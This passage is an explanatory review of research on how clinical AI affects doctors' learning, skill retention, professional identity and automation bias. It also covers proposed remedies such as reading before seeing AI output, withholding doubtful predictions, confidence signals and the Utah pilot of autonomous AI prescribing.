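A randomized trial that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026 tested learning more directly, in another occupation. In the trial, 52 software engineers did a task that required a programming library they didn't know, and half could use an AI assistant. All then took a quiz on the library without AI. The half with the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%. Anthropic sells AI to programmers, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

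The trial supports the idea that people learn less when AI spares them the effort. The size of the loss may be different in medicine, because the engineers did one short task and took the quiz right afterwards, while a medical trainee sees the same diseases for years and has seniors who question her about them.

Programmers get feedback even without AI because faulty code often fails when they run it, but a trainee who overlooks an adenoma gets no such signal. Trainees may therefore learn less than programmers do from working alone, and more from software that shows them what they missed.

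The comparison fits LLMs better than software that marks images. An LLM can write a whole list of diagnoses for a trainee, much as the assistant could write code for the engineers. Colonoscopy software only marks a spot, so the trainee still has to steer the camera, examine the growth and decide what it is.

### A warning about chatbots, and the case for AI tutors

In August 2026 Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, argued in *The Guardian* against the use of chatbots in medical training. According to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese report on their article, they argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not.

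Bajaj and Sakran give the example of the list of possible diagnoses that teachers ask trainees to produce. A trainee used to struggle, write an incomplete list and learn from the gaps, sometimes with embarrassment. Now she can ask OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and get a nearly perfect list that includes diseases she had never considered. Bajaj and Sakran also cite a study in which specialised medical chatbots answered medical questions less well than general ones such as ChatGPT, so trainees could also learn a chatbot's mistakes. They want trainees to work through some cases regularly without AI.

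Young doctors use the AI tool OpenEvidence heavily. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA* of about 271 million questions that US clinicians put to the tool. Physicians within ten years of graduation used it about 2.5 times as much as their share of the workforce would predict, and doctors still in specialist training used it 1.8 times as much. But fewer than one in seven of physicians' questions concerned diagnosis, while a third concerned treatment and management. The study didn't measure what users learned, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

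Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches students and residents, describes the difference between generations from her own experience in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). She uses AI all the time and thinks it has made her a better doctor, but she already knew how to do the job when AI arrived.

Supporters of AI tutors accept much of this but would change when trainees see the AI's answer. Sullivan (2026), in *The real test of an AI tutor*, argues that a good tutor makes clinicians think before they check. He draws on the idea of desirable difficulties, which slow people down during practice but help them remember what they learned. Such a tutor could withhold its list of diagnoses until the trainee had written hers, then show her what she had left out. She would still do the exercise that Bajaj and Sakran want to save, and could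 do it on every case.

Oettl and colleagues are less worried about ordinary clinical AI, because they think doctors learn from having to confirm or override its suggestions. That seems plausible for doctors who know enough to judge the suggestions, but beginners often don't, and they can accept a suggestion with one click.

Supervision may help trainees learn to diagnose when they use AI. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* followed 372 senior medical students through a year of hospital placements, where experienced teachers guided their use of diagnostic AI. Students who took part more in AI-assisted diagnosis later scored higher on AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy scored higher on critical thinking. However, students reported all of these measures themselves in surveys, so the scores may not reflect how well they diagnose.

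A commentary in *Nature Medicine* recommends that students learn to reason without AI before learning when to trust it, according to Developments Today's *Why the warning is gaining urgency*. Teachers may find the second stage difficult. Trainees often understand the technology better than their supervisors do, as El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) point out in *Deskilling dilemma*.

### What schools and training bodies ask for

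Some professional bodies have begun to issue guidance. In 2026 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI, which Pedersen and colleagues cite. The curriculum is a position statement, so hospitals are not obliged to provide the training it recommends. In November 2026 two medical educators and an AI expert urged American medical school leaders to quickly change what they teach and how they teach it, according to *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

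The American hospital group Banner Health examines every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule practice sessions without digital aids and to accept that trainees will be slower in them. They also want examiners to assess how trainees reach their answers, and to give more weight to tasks that require them to produce a diagnosis instead of recognising one.

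Many older requirements only count cases. US federal rules, for example, require a new reader of mammograms to have interpreted 240 examinations under supervision in the six months before qualifying. Such a count was a rough measure of practice when trainees had to find every abnormality themselves, but it is less informative when software marks abnormalities for them. All six doctors in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues had completed the required 500 colonoscopies, including three who had used software that marked polyps. Researchers needed a separate check with the AI off to find out what each doctor could do alone.

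## How AI changes doctors' view of their profession

A doctor who can still diagnose without AI may spend much of her day approving or correcting software's diagnoses. Researchers who study how this affects her view of the job use the term "professional identity". Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022), in *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a person's answer to the question "Who am I as a professional?" A doctor's answer depends largely on the tasks she does, the judgement she uses and her standing with patients and colleagues.

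Jussupow and colleagues distinguish two ways technology can threaten doctors' professional identity. Threats to recognition concern expertise and status. For example, patients may think less of a radiologist if a machine can find the same tumour. Threats to capabilities concern the work itself, such as having less control over tests and diagnoses or less opportunity to care for patients. AI could also strengthen doctors' identity by taking over routine work and leaving them more time for patients and hard cases.

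### Radiologists who disagreed with the AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of fieldwork with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. The fieldwork included more than 500 hours of observation, over 1,000 cases and 33 interviews. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In most cases the result differed from their opinion, and none of the three AI tools explained its results.

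The chest radiologists, who were checking CT scans for lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer), took these disagreements seriously. When the software circled a spot they had not flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and checked older scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his findings. When the software failed one afternoon, another radiologist put the case aside while she tried to get the AI result, then reluctantly wrote her report without it.

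American breast radiologists, who each assessed over 100 patients on a typical day, usually dismissed the software's marks after a quick look. Many were on scars or harmless calcium deposits. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. When the radiologists found something suspicious that the software had not marked, they disregarded the missing mark too. Missing marks had much more influence on the NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment. But the American radiologists had reached their own view before they saw the AI's, and they had learned from years of false alarms to discount it.

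The third department used AI to estimate bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has matured. Radiologists normally compare an X-ray of the hand with textbook images for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", and roughly agreed with the radiologist in only about a third of cases. In one case, a radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the software put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Such disagreements still unsettled her, and she said, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages."

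Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the differences between the departments depended on whether the AI helped with something the radiologists were unsure about, how much time they had, and what else they could examine. A CT scan has many slices to search, while a bone-age X-ray is a single picture. Hostility to AI doesn't seem to explain the differences, because radiologists in all three departments had similarly positive attitudes to it.

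They also argue that when doctors don't engage with AI results, the work is close to automation. That would be true if doctors accepted the results without thinking, but these radiologists mostly ignored them and still made the diagnosis themselves, with an extra step added to their work.

Radiologists tend to think the radiologist is right when a radiologist and AI disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Perspectives Among Turkish Radiologists*, Eren Güzel and Bozer (2025) surveyed 244 radiologists, of whom 93 had used AI and 41 had seen it disagree with a radiologist. Thirty-seven of the 41 considered the radiologist's reading the valid one. The study did not check these opinions against patient outcomes, so it could not establish who was right. The extra cancers found with AI in the Swedish MASAI trial suggest that radiologists are sometimes too confident.

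### The doctor as validator

In *Ontological deskilling*, the immunologist Anastasios Germenis summarises other authors' concern that doctors will gradually stop making independent judgements and instead passively approve what the software proposes. He illustrates the concern with the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone did better than doctors who could consult it.

That trial is weak evidence that doctors are becoming validators. If the doctors in it had simply approved GPT-4's answers, they should have scored much closer to the model, unless their own prompts produced worse answers. The radiologists observed by Lebovitz and colleagues made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so they weren't validators either. The term fits better when doctors see the software's result first, as when a radiologist opens a mammogram already rated low-risk.

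Germenis considers the validator account incomplete because it is based on fixed disease categories. Precision medicine, which tailors treatment to biological differences between patients, increasingly groups people by molecular markers or predicted risk, so two patients with the same traditional diagnosis may be placed in different groups. A doctor could keep all her skills and find that they no longer fit the categories she has to work with. Germenis calls this "ontological deskilling".

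His argument is philosophical, and he offers no measurements of doctors, but it raises a practical problem for doctors who validate AI output. If an algorithm assigns a patient to a risk group from a complex pattern in her data, the doctor may have nothing to check the result against, unlike a radiologist, who can compare the algorithm's marks with the scan itself.

Pathologists have begun to describe a similar change. *From glass to pixel* (2026), a pathologist's analysis of his profession based partly on personal experience, argues that pathologists' authority long depended on repeatedly examining tissue, a practice each generation taught the next. Now they also produce and organise the data that algorithms use. *The Augmented Cytopathologist* (2026) is more hopeful, and suggests that supervising AI could strengthen the role of specialists who diagnose disease from cells, because someone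 has to combine the different kinds of information and vouch for the diagnosis. Neither paper tests whether pathologists in general share these views.

### Who feels threatened

Jussupow and colleagues surveyed 164 medical students and 42 physicians between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about "Sherlock", an imaginary AI system modelled on IBM's Watson, whose treatment recommendations matched those of panels of cancer experts 90% of the time. They rated statements about it from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).

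| Average score | Students | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to recognition | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| Threat to capabilities | 3.25 | 2.72 |
| Resistance to the system | 3.58 | 3.13 |

Students felt more threatened on both counts. One feared that a physician would become "more someone who operates a machine than being a doctor". Others thought AI would free up time to see more patients or give more personal care, though one expected managers to respond by demanding faster decisions.

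When the researchers accounted for both kinds of threat, people who felt their capabilities were threatened were more resistant to the system, Sherlock, but threats to recognition had no clear direct link with resistance. This suggests that doctors mind losing control over their work more than losing status. But the questions about threats to capabilities and resistance overlapped. One asked whether participants feared having less control over medical decisions, and another asked whether they wanted Sherlock to change how they made clinical decisions. Anyone who disliked the system would probably give similar answers to both.

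A newer German survey also found that students felt more threatened by AI than clinicians did. For *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 students and 65 clinicians in the winter of 2024–25. The two groups had largely similar expectations of AI, and people who expected it to improve medical practice did not feel significantly less threatened. If that is right, showing doctors that an AI system is accurate may do little to ease their worries about their role.

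The difference between students and doctors isn't universal. In *Dual dimensions of artificial intelligence use among medical academia*, a 2025 national survey, medical staff agreed more strongly than students that AI devalues the profession. Feeling threatened may also have little effect on whether people use AI. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* (2026), factors such as usefulness explained 78.3% of the variation in psychology staff's intention to use generative AI, and adding identity threat raised this to 78.7%. Doctors may respond differently.

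### Interviews about heart tracings

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, show that doctors can use automated diagnosis for decades and still make their own diagnoses. Many ECG machines print an interpretation beside the trace. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians, including emergency doctors, cardiologists, anaesthetists and general practitioners (GPs), about these printouts and future AI. The interviews lasted a median of 21 minutes.

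Most of the doctors did not trust the printouts, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore them. Disagreeing with one could still be frightening. One junior doctor said "I was terrified" about a printout with a diagnosis of a serious heart attack that the doctor could not find on the trace.

None of the 23 participants suggested that AI might make them redundant, but some feared that future doctors would stop practising interpretation and lose the skill. One consultant thought AI might make doctors "lazy" but accepted this because "we always lose skills as technology develops".

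The clinicians disagreed about whether future AI should name a disease or only highlight abnormalities. Highlighting leaves more of the diagnosis to the doctor, who also knows the patient's symptoms and history. Most said they wouldn't need to know how the software reached its answer if it was accurate enough, but they were imagining a system they had not used. The American radiologists had tools with good published results and still wanted reasons when the AI contradicted them.

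### General practitioners and time for patients

Many UK GPs now use AI, mostly for paperwork. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 1,004 UK GPs in January 2026 and found that 52% used generative AI in their clinical work (*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, 2026). Of these, 51% used it to write letters and 28% to suggest diagnoses.

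Of all the GPs, 46% saw AI as a helpful collaborator, 21% as a simple tool like a stethoscope, and 10% as a potential competitor. The rest were unsure. Asked about the next ten years, 22% expected AI to make their work more meaningful, 19% expected it to make their work less meaningful, and 37% expected no effect. Among the GPs asked which skills AI could most affect, 48% chose diagnostic problem-solving, 6% empathy, and 4% physical examination. A GP who values her work mainly for the contact with patients may therefore feel less threatened than one who takes most pride in her diagnoses.

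Seventy percent of the GPs who used AI said it had reduced their work burden. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, 61% of US doctors said generative AI let them spend more time on patient care. These figures cover all uses of AI, and much of the time saved probably comes from letters and notes. At the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied, diagnostic AI took extra time, even on simple cases.

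### Worry about losing skills

The widely reported finding that 77% of US physicians worry about deskilling comes from the same Wolters Kluwer survey. Ipsos polled 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to clinicians. Seventy percent of the nurses were also worried. But the question was about deskilling in general, so the 77% may include doctors who worried only about their students or colleagues.

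The American Medical Association asked about each group separately in its larger 2026 survey. Seventy percent of physicians rated their concern that current students and residents would lose skills at 4 or 5 out of 5, while 40% gave that rating for their colleagues and 28% for themselves. Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians with under ten years in practice (35%) than among those with over thirty (21%).

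Doctors may have good reason to worry more about trainees, who have had less time to build skills without AI. They may also find it easier to imagine other people becoming dependent on AI. These surveys measure worry, and studies that tested experienced colonoscopists have produced conflicting results on whether AI weakens their skills.

### Fear of replacement and demand for radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Their number has instead grown steadily, and forecasters expect it to rise by at least 26% over the next three decades, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

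Predictions like Hinton's may still have discouraged some students from choosing radiology. In a survey of Canadian medical students that Bo Gong and colleagues published in 2019, one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that, because of AI, they would not consider it. The survey did not follow the students to see what they chose. Hospitals, meanwhile, kept looking for radiologists. US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine Works in Progress. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the UK had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024.

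People already working in radiology have been fairly calm about their jobs. Chen, Wu and colleagues surveyed 3,666 Chinese trainees in 2020 and 2021 for *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Thirty percent agreed that AI might reduce the demand for radiologists, while 78% thought radiologists should embrace it. In a 2021 Italian survey described in *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (2026), 89% of radiologists were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI, but 60% saw a risk to their reputation compared with other doctors.

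In a Swiss survey described in *Health Care Professionals' Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers* (2025), students were more likely than radiologists to see AI as a threat to the specialty, while the radiologists feared losing work to other specialties. If software can interpret a scan, a surgeon or cardiologist may see less need to ask a radiologist. That would threaten radiologists' standing even if the total number of jobs kept growing.

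The growth so far doesn't show that radiologists' jobs are safe from AI. Demand for scans has risen, and AI can greatly reduce the number of readings while cutting few posts, as in the Norwegian estimate for breast screening. Also, most AI products radiologists used in the past decade did one narrow task, such as finding lung nodules. Software that could interpret most kinds of scan and write the reports would replace much more of their work.

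## Ways to reduce errors, strain and skill loss

Most proposed remedies change when doctors see the AI's output or what they see alongside it. Researchers have tested several of these, usually with prepared cases and deliberate AI errors. Other measures use practice and testing to maintain doctors' own skills. Some clinics instead use software whose results no doctor checks.

### Reading first

Radiologists who record their opinion before the AI result appears search the whole scan without AI marks to draw their eye or reassure them. This should protect them against errors of omission in particular. They also practice reading without AI on every case. Mock jurors blamed a radiologist less for missing a brain bleed when the radiologist had worked this way.

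Reading a scan before seeing the AI's findings may add little time. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool that showed its findings either at the start or after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. Making a provisional decision did not lengthen the task. But the radiologists who made one were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Reading first may protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them use all of the AI's advice less.

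Doctors using a large language model (LLM) may lose a little more time by answering first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first averaged 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 631. Chance could explain this difference, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. The model also often repeated the answer of a doctor who went first. A hospital could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer from the model until it has produced its own.

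Doctors who read a scan before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, that measured how often this happens. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps (coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the software). Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggested BI-RADS categories by one step. The radiologists saw half of these altered suggestions before deciding and half afterwards.

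The table shows how often a wrong suggestion swayed them.

| | Suggestion seen first | Radiologist decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI without heatmaps | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| AI with heatmaps | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Whether radiologists read the image before or after seeing the AI's suggestion made almost no difference. Reading first may even have done worse than it appears from the table, because the radiologists who read first were right before they changed their minds to follow a wrong suggestion, while some of those who saw the suggestion first might have made the same mistake alone.

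A one-step error is easy to accept, though, especially for someone undecided between two neighbouring categories. Reading first probably helps more with missed cancers, because a radiologist who has already found a tumour has little reason to dismiss it when the software doesn't mark it. The American breast radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed read first and disregarded missing marks.

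A clinic can also limit what the late result can change. The safety net in the German screening study could add a recall but not remove one. But Eisemann and colleagues learned from users that the worklist showed the software's "normal" tag before anyone opened the scan, so radiologists didn't always start without a hint from the AI. Some read all the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. A hospital that wants an independent first reading has to hide such tags and avoid sorting the list by risk, because the order would also reveal the AI's assessment.

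*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested the reverse order, with the AI as first reader and a radiologist as second. The odds that the radiologist would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI flagged more healthy women.

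### Withholding doubtful output

If the software is probably wrong about a patient, it may be safer not to show the doctor its prediction. Engineers call this selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 259 US hospital clinicians, about three-quarters of them physicians.

Each clinician reviewed the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. In the other six, one group saw an AI score for every condition. The other group saw the same scores, except that a message saying the model was deferring to them replaced the wrong ones.

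The results below cover only the conditions that the AI scored incorrectly and a few whose correct scores the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

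Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Overall accuracy improved but remained seven points lower than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld score meant neither yes nor no, but many may still have read it as no. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily and seemed more likely. Similarly, radiologists reading mammograms tend to overlook cancers that the software has left unmarked. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in acute respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily. If so, withholding scores could leave patients worse off than its effect on accuracy suggests.

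The 78 participants who had used decision-support software in practice did much better. Withholding the scores fully restored their accuracy, and their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other participants. People may learn from using AI what a withheld score means, but the experienced participants were also older and more often physicians, so something other than experience with the software may explain the difference.

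The experiment gave selective prediction an advantage it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and withheld every wrong score. Real software has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, so it will still show the errors it makes with high confidence. Withholding scores also made the cases feel slightly harder. Participants rated their difficulty 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI.

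### Confidence signals and reminders

Software can instead show all its advice with a warning about how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by the researchers who had earlier planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious, deliberate errors in three cases.

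One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. The group that saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning on average across the six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores in the other three by about 15 points.

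In the earlier trial, the planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on average. The signals may therefore recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval also includes benefits too small to matter. The trial required participants to have at least 10 hours of training in using LLMs, so doctors without training might respond differently.

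The bigger doubt is whether the lights would work on errors that nobody planted. Other models can probably spot mistakes that researchers write into ChatGPT's advice. But LLMs learn from much the same texts, so they may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* similarly notes that people who settle disagreements over eye photographs can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them.

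A reminder can also appear only when the doctor and the AI disagree. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this online with 96 physicians in four groups of 24. The physicians diagnosed ten cases from a Chinese licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's answers and could change their own.

Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 72% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 59% in the control group. They also reported less mental effort. Physicians told that they bore full responsibility did no better than the control group, which suggests that the threat of blame does not by itself make doctors better at catching errors. A group told that doctors and developers shared responsibility equally got only 50% right, though the difference from the control group could be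 due to chance.

Both the reminder group and the shared-responsibility group changed their answers more often than the control group. The reminder therefore seems to have helped physicians change the answers that were wrong, not just follow the AI more often. But the groups were small, and everyone knew which instructions they had. Liu and Wu warn that doctors may stop noticing such reminders after months of use.

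### Heatmaps and other explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the doctor check how the software reached its result. If a heatmap highlights a harmless scar, the radiologist can see why the software called the scan suspicious and dismiss it. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps roughly halved the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists followed. The least experienced radiologists gained most when the suggestion came first, and their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced were still misled about one time in six.

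The study probably overstates how much heatmaps would help in a clinic. The round with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice. The researchers had also altered the suggestions by hand, while the heatmaps probably still showed what had influenced the software's original result. A mismatch between the two could have alerted the radiologists to an error. When software in a clinic makes a mistake, its suggestion and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and may agree.

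Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found much less benefit in an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heatmaps accompanied the predictions, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Some of these heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have been a useful warning that the predictions were unreliable.

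Sánchez cautions that most heatmaps and similar explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction. Small changes to the image can alter them, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A convincing explanation might therefore increase a doctor's trust without helping her judge whether the prediction is right. For LLMs, he cites a review that favours a clear display of uncertainty, set rules for when to involve someone else, and links to identified sources, which a doctor can open and read.

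### Scheduled work without AI

Changing what the screen shows may reduce errors, but it won't necessarily preserve doctors' ability to work without the software. The usual proposal is to schedule some work with the AI off, as airlines do when they have pilots fly by hand. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, pilots began to miss warnings, trust the equipment too much and lose manual skills when autopilots spread in the 1970s and 1980s. The industry responded with research, redesigned equipment and training. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable.

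Hand-flying may not preserve all the skills a pilot needs. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This is a concern for doctors, whose diagnostic work is mostly mental.

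Another difference is that a pilot can fly by hand on a clear day with little extra risk to the passengers, while a patient examined without AI may get a less thorough examination. In the large study at US veterans' hospitals, computer-aided detection raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by nearly five percentage points relative to hospitals without it. If that applies elsewhere, doctors who do 100 colonoscopies without AI for practice will find no adenoma in about five patients in whom they would have found at least one with AI. Most adenomas are small, and few would ever become cancer, but these patients take on the added risk without benefiting from the doctor's practice.

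Nobody knows how much practice without AI is enough to prevent skill loss either. The Polish doctors studied by Budzyń and colleagues kept doing colonoscopies without AI, but their adenoma detection rate (ADR) still fell, while the Japanese doctors also kept doing them and had no decline.

Radiologists can practise unaided on every scan without depriving patients of the AI's benefits if they read the scan before seeing the AI's output. This is harder to arrange in colonoscopy, where the doctor would have to inspect the same stretch of bowel twice.

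### Test sets and monitoring

Doctors can practise on test sets with known answers without affecting any patient. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year sees only about 40 women with cancer. With a test set, she can see 40 cancers in an hour and learn immediately which ones she missed. Radiologists in the British screening programme have taken such tests for decades through a scheme called PERFORMS.

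Even a test with 40 cancers gives only a rough measure of one doctor's skill. If she finds 32 of them, her sensitivity on the test is 80%, but her true sensitivity on similar cases could be from about 65% to 90%. Doctors also read cases differently when they know they are being tested, so a test with the AI off can show that a doctor has kept her ability, but not that she uses it in routine work.

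Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that inserts images of fictional weapons among the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can measure how many they catch. A hospital could similarly mix stored images of cancers into a radiologist's worklist. Radiologists would have to spend time reading these extra images, though, and someone would have to remove each one before the clinic tried to recall a fictitious patient.

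Hospitals could also use routine results to monitor skills, but these are nearly useless for spotting a decline in one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, the size of the Polish decline, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI before the fall and 820 after it. A doctor who did 300 a year with the AI off would take more than five years to complete both sets. Routine results can reveal a decline across a whole department much sooner.

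Hospitals can also track how often doctors agree with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, was designed to do this with four readers at each of two sites, who would read 18 chest X-rays in each of 10 sessions over three months. Rising agreement could be an early sign of automation bias, or it could mean that the readers had learned when the software was right. To tell these apart, a hospital has to include cases in which it knows the AI is wrong.

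Sánchez suggests using the rate at which doctors override AI and regular audits of their unassisted performance as safety indicators. He says both proposals still need testing. He also cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that clinicians should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. These records would give a hospital the data to monitor disagreement with the AI, but doctors who are already short of time would have to type more.

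### What hospitals and official bodies have done

Hospitals may put more effort into choosing AI than into monitoring how doctors use it afterwards. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for doctors to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital can monitor its AI without reporting it in a study.

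Banner Health already vets AI tools before trainees use them, and Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Other hospitals are still deciding which skills to protect. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at a conference that Tanner covered in November 2026.

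Official bodies have mostly given advice. In voluntary guidance, AHRQ encourages hospitals to ask vendors about known failures, add AI to their incident-reporting systems and compare each product's performance in use with the vendor's figures. It also wants clinicians to learn when to rely on a tool and when to question it, but acknowledges that many may receive new tools with little explanation.

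*Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026) reports a warning from Christine Nellemann, chair of the Danish Council on Ethics, in November 2026 that growing use of AI could cause doctors to lose skills and affect patient safety. She wants doctors to know their profession thoroughly enough to take over when the technology fails. The council has only issued a warning. It advises politicians and public authorities and can't tell hospitals how to train or test their staff.

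Pesapane and his colleagues suggest that radiologists first read images unaided and record their opinion, learn how AI commonly fails, and study cases in which they and the software disagreed. Their own results are a reason not to rely on the first step alone.

### Removing the doctor's check

A doctor's check is worth having only if she corrects more of the AI's errors than she introduces and her time has no better use. Where the software is good enough, a clinic could drop the check. Doctors would then no longer have to review thousands of nearly identical negative results, and losing the skill would matter less.

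The best-established example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people with diabetes, published in 2018, software working without specialist review detected the disease with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both figures met the targets set in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration, which authorised the product the same year. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

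If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software, at the trial's accuracy, would refer 174 of them and miss 26. It would also refer 74 healthy patients and clear the other 726. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so false alarms take up time but rarely lead to wrong treatment. The 26 patients with missed disease go unexamined until their next test.

That is easier to accept for retinopathy than for many diseases, because the disease usually develops slowly and patients return every year. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations. Without the software, they would often not be examined at all, which is much worse than having a test that misses 13% of cases.

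Utah is removing the physician's check in stages, for treatment as well as diagnosis. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

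This puts most of the physician's effort at the start, when people know least about how the system behaves. It also limits the pilot to a condition for which a wrong prescription seldom does serious harm. But even if the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%.

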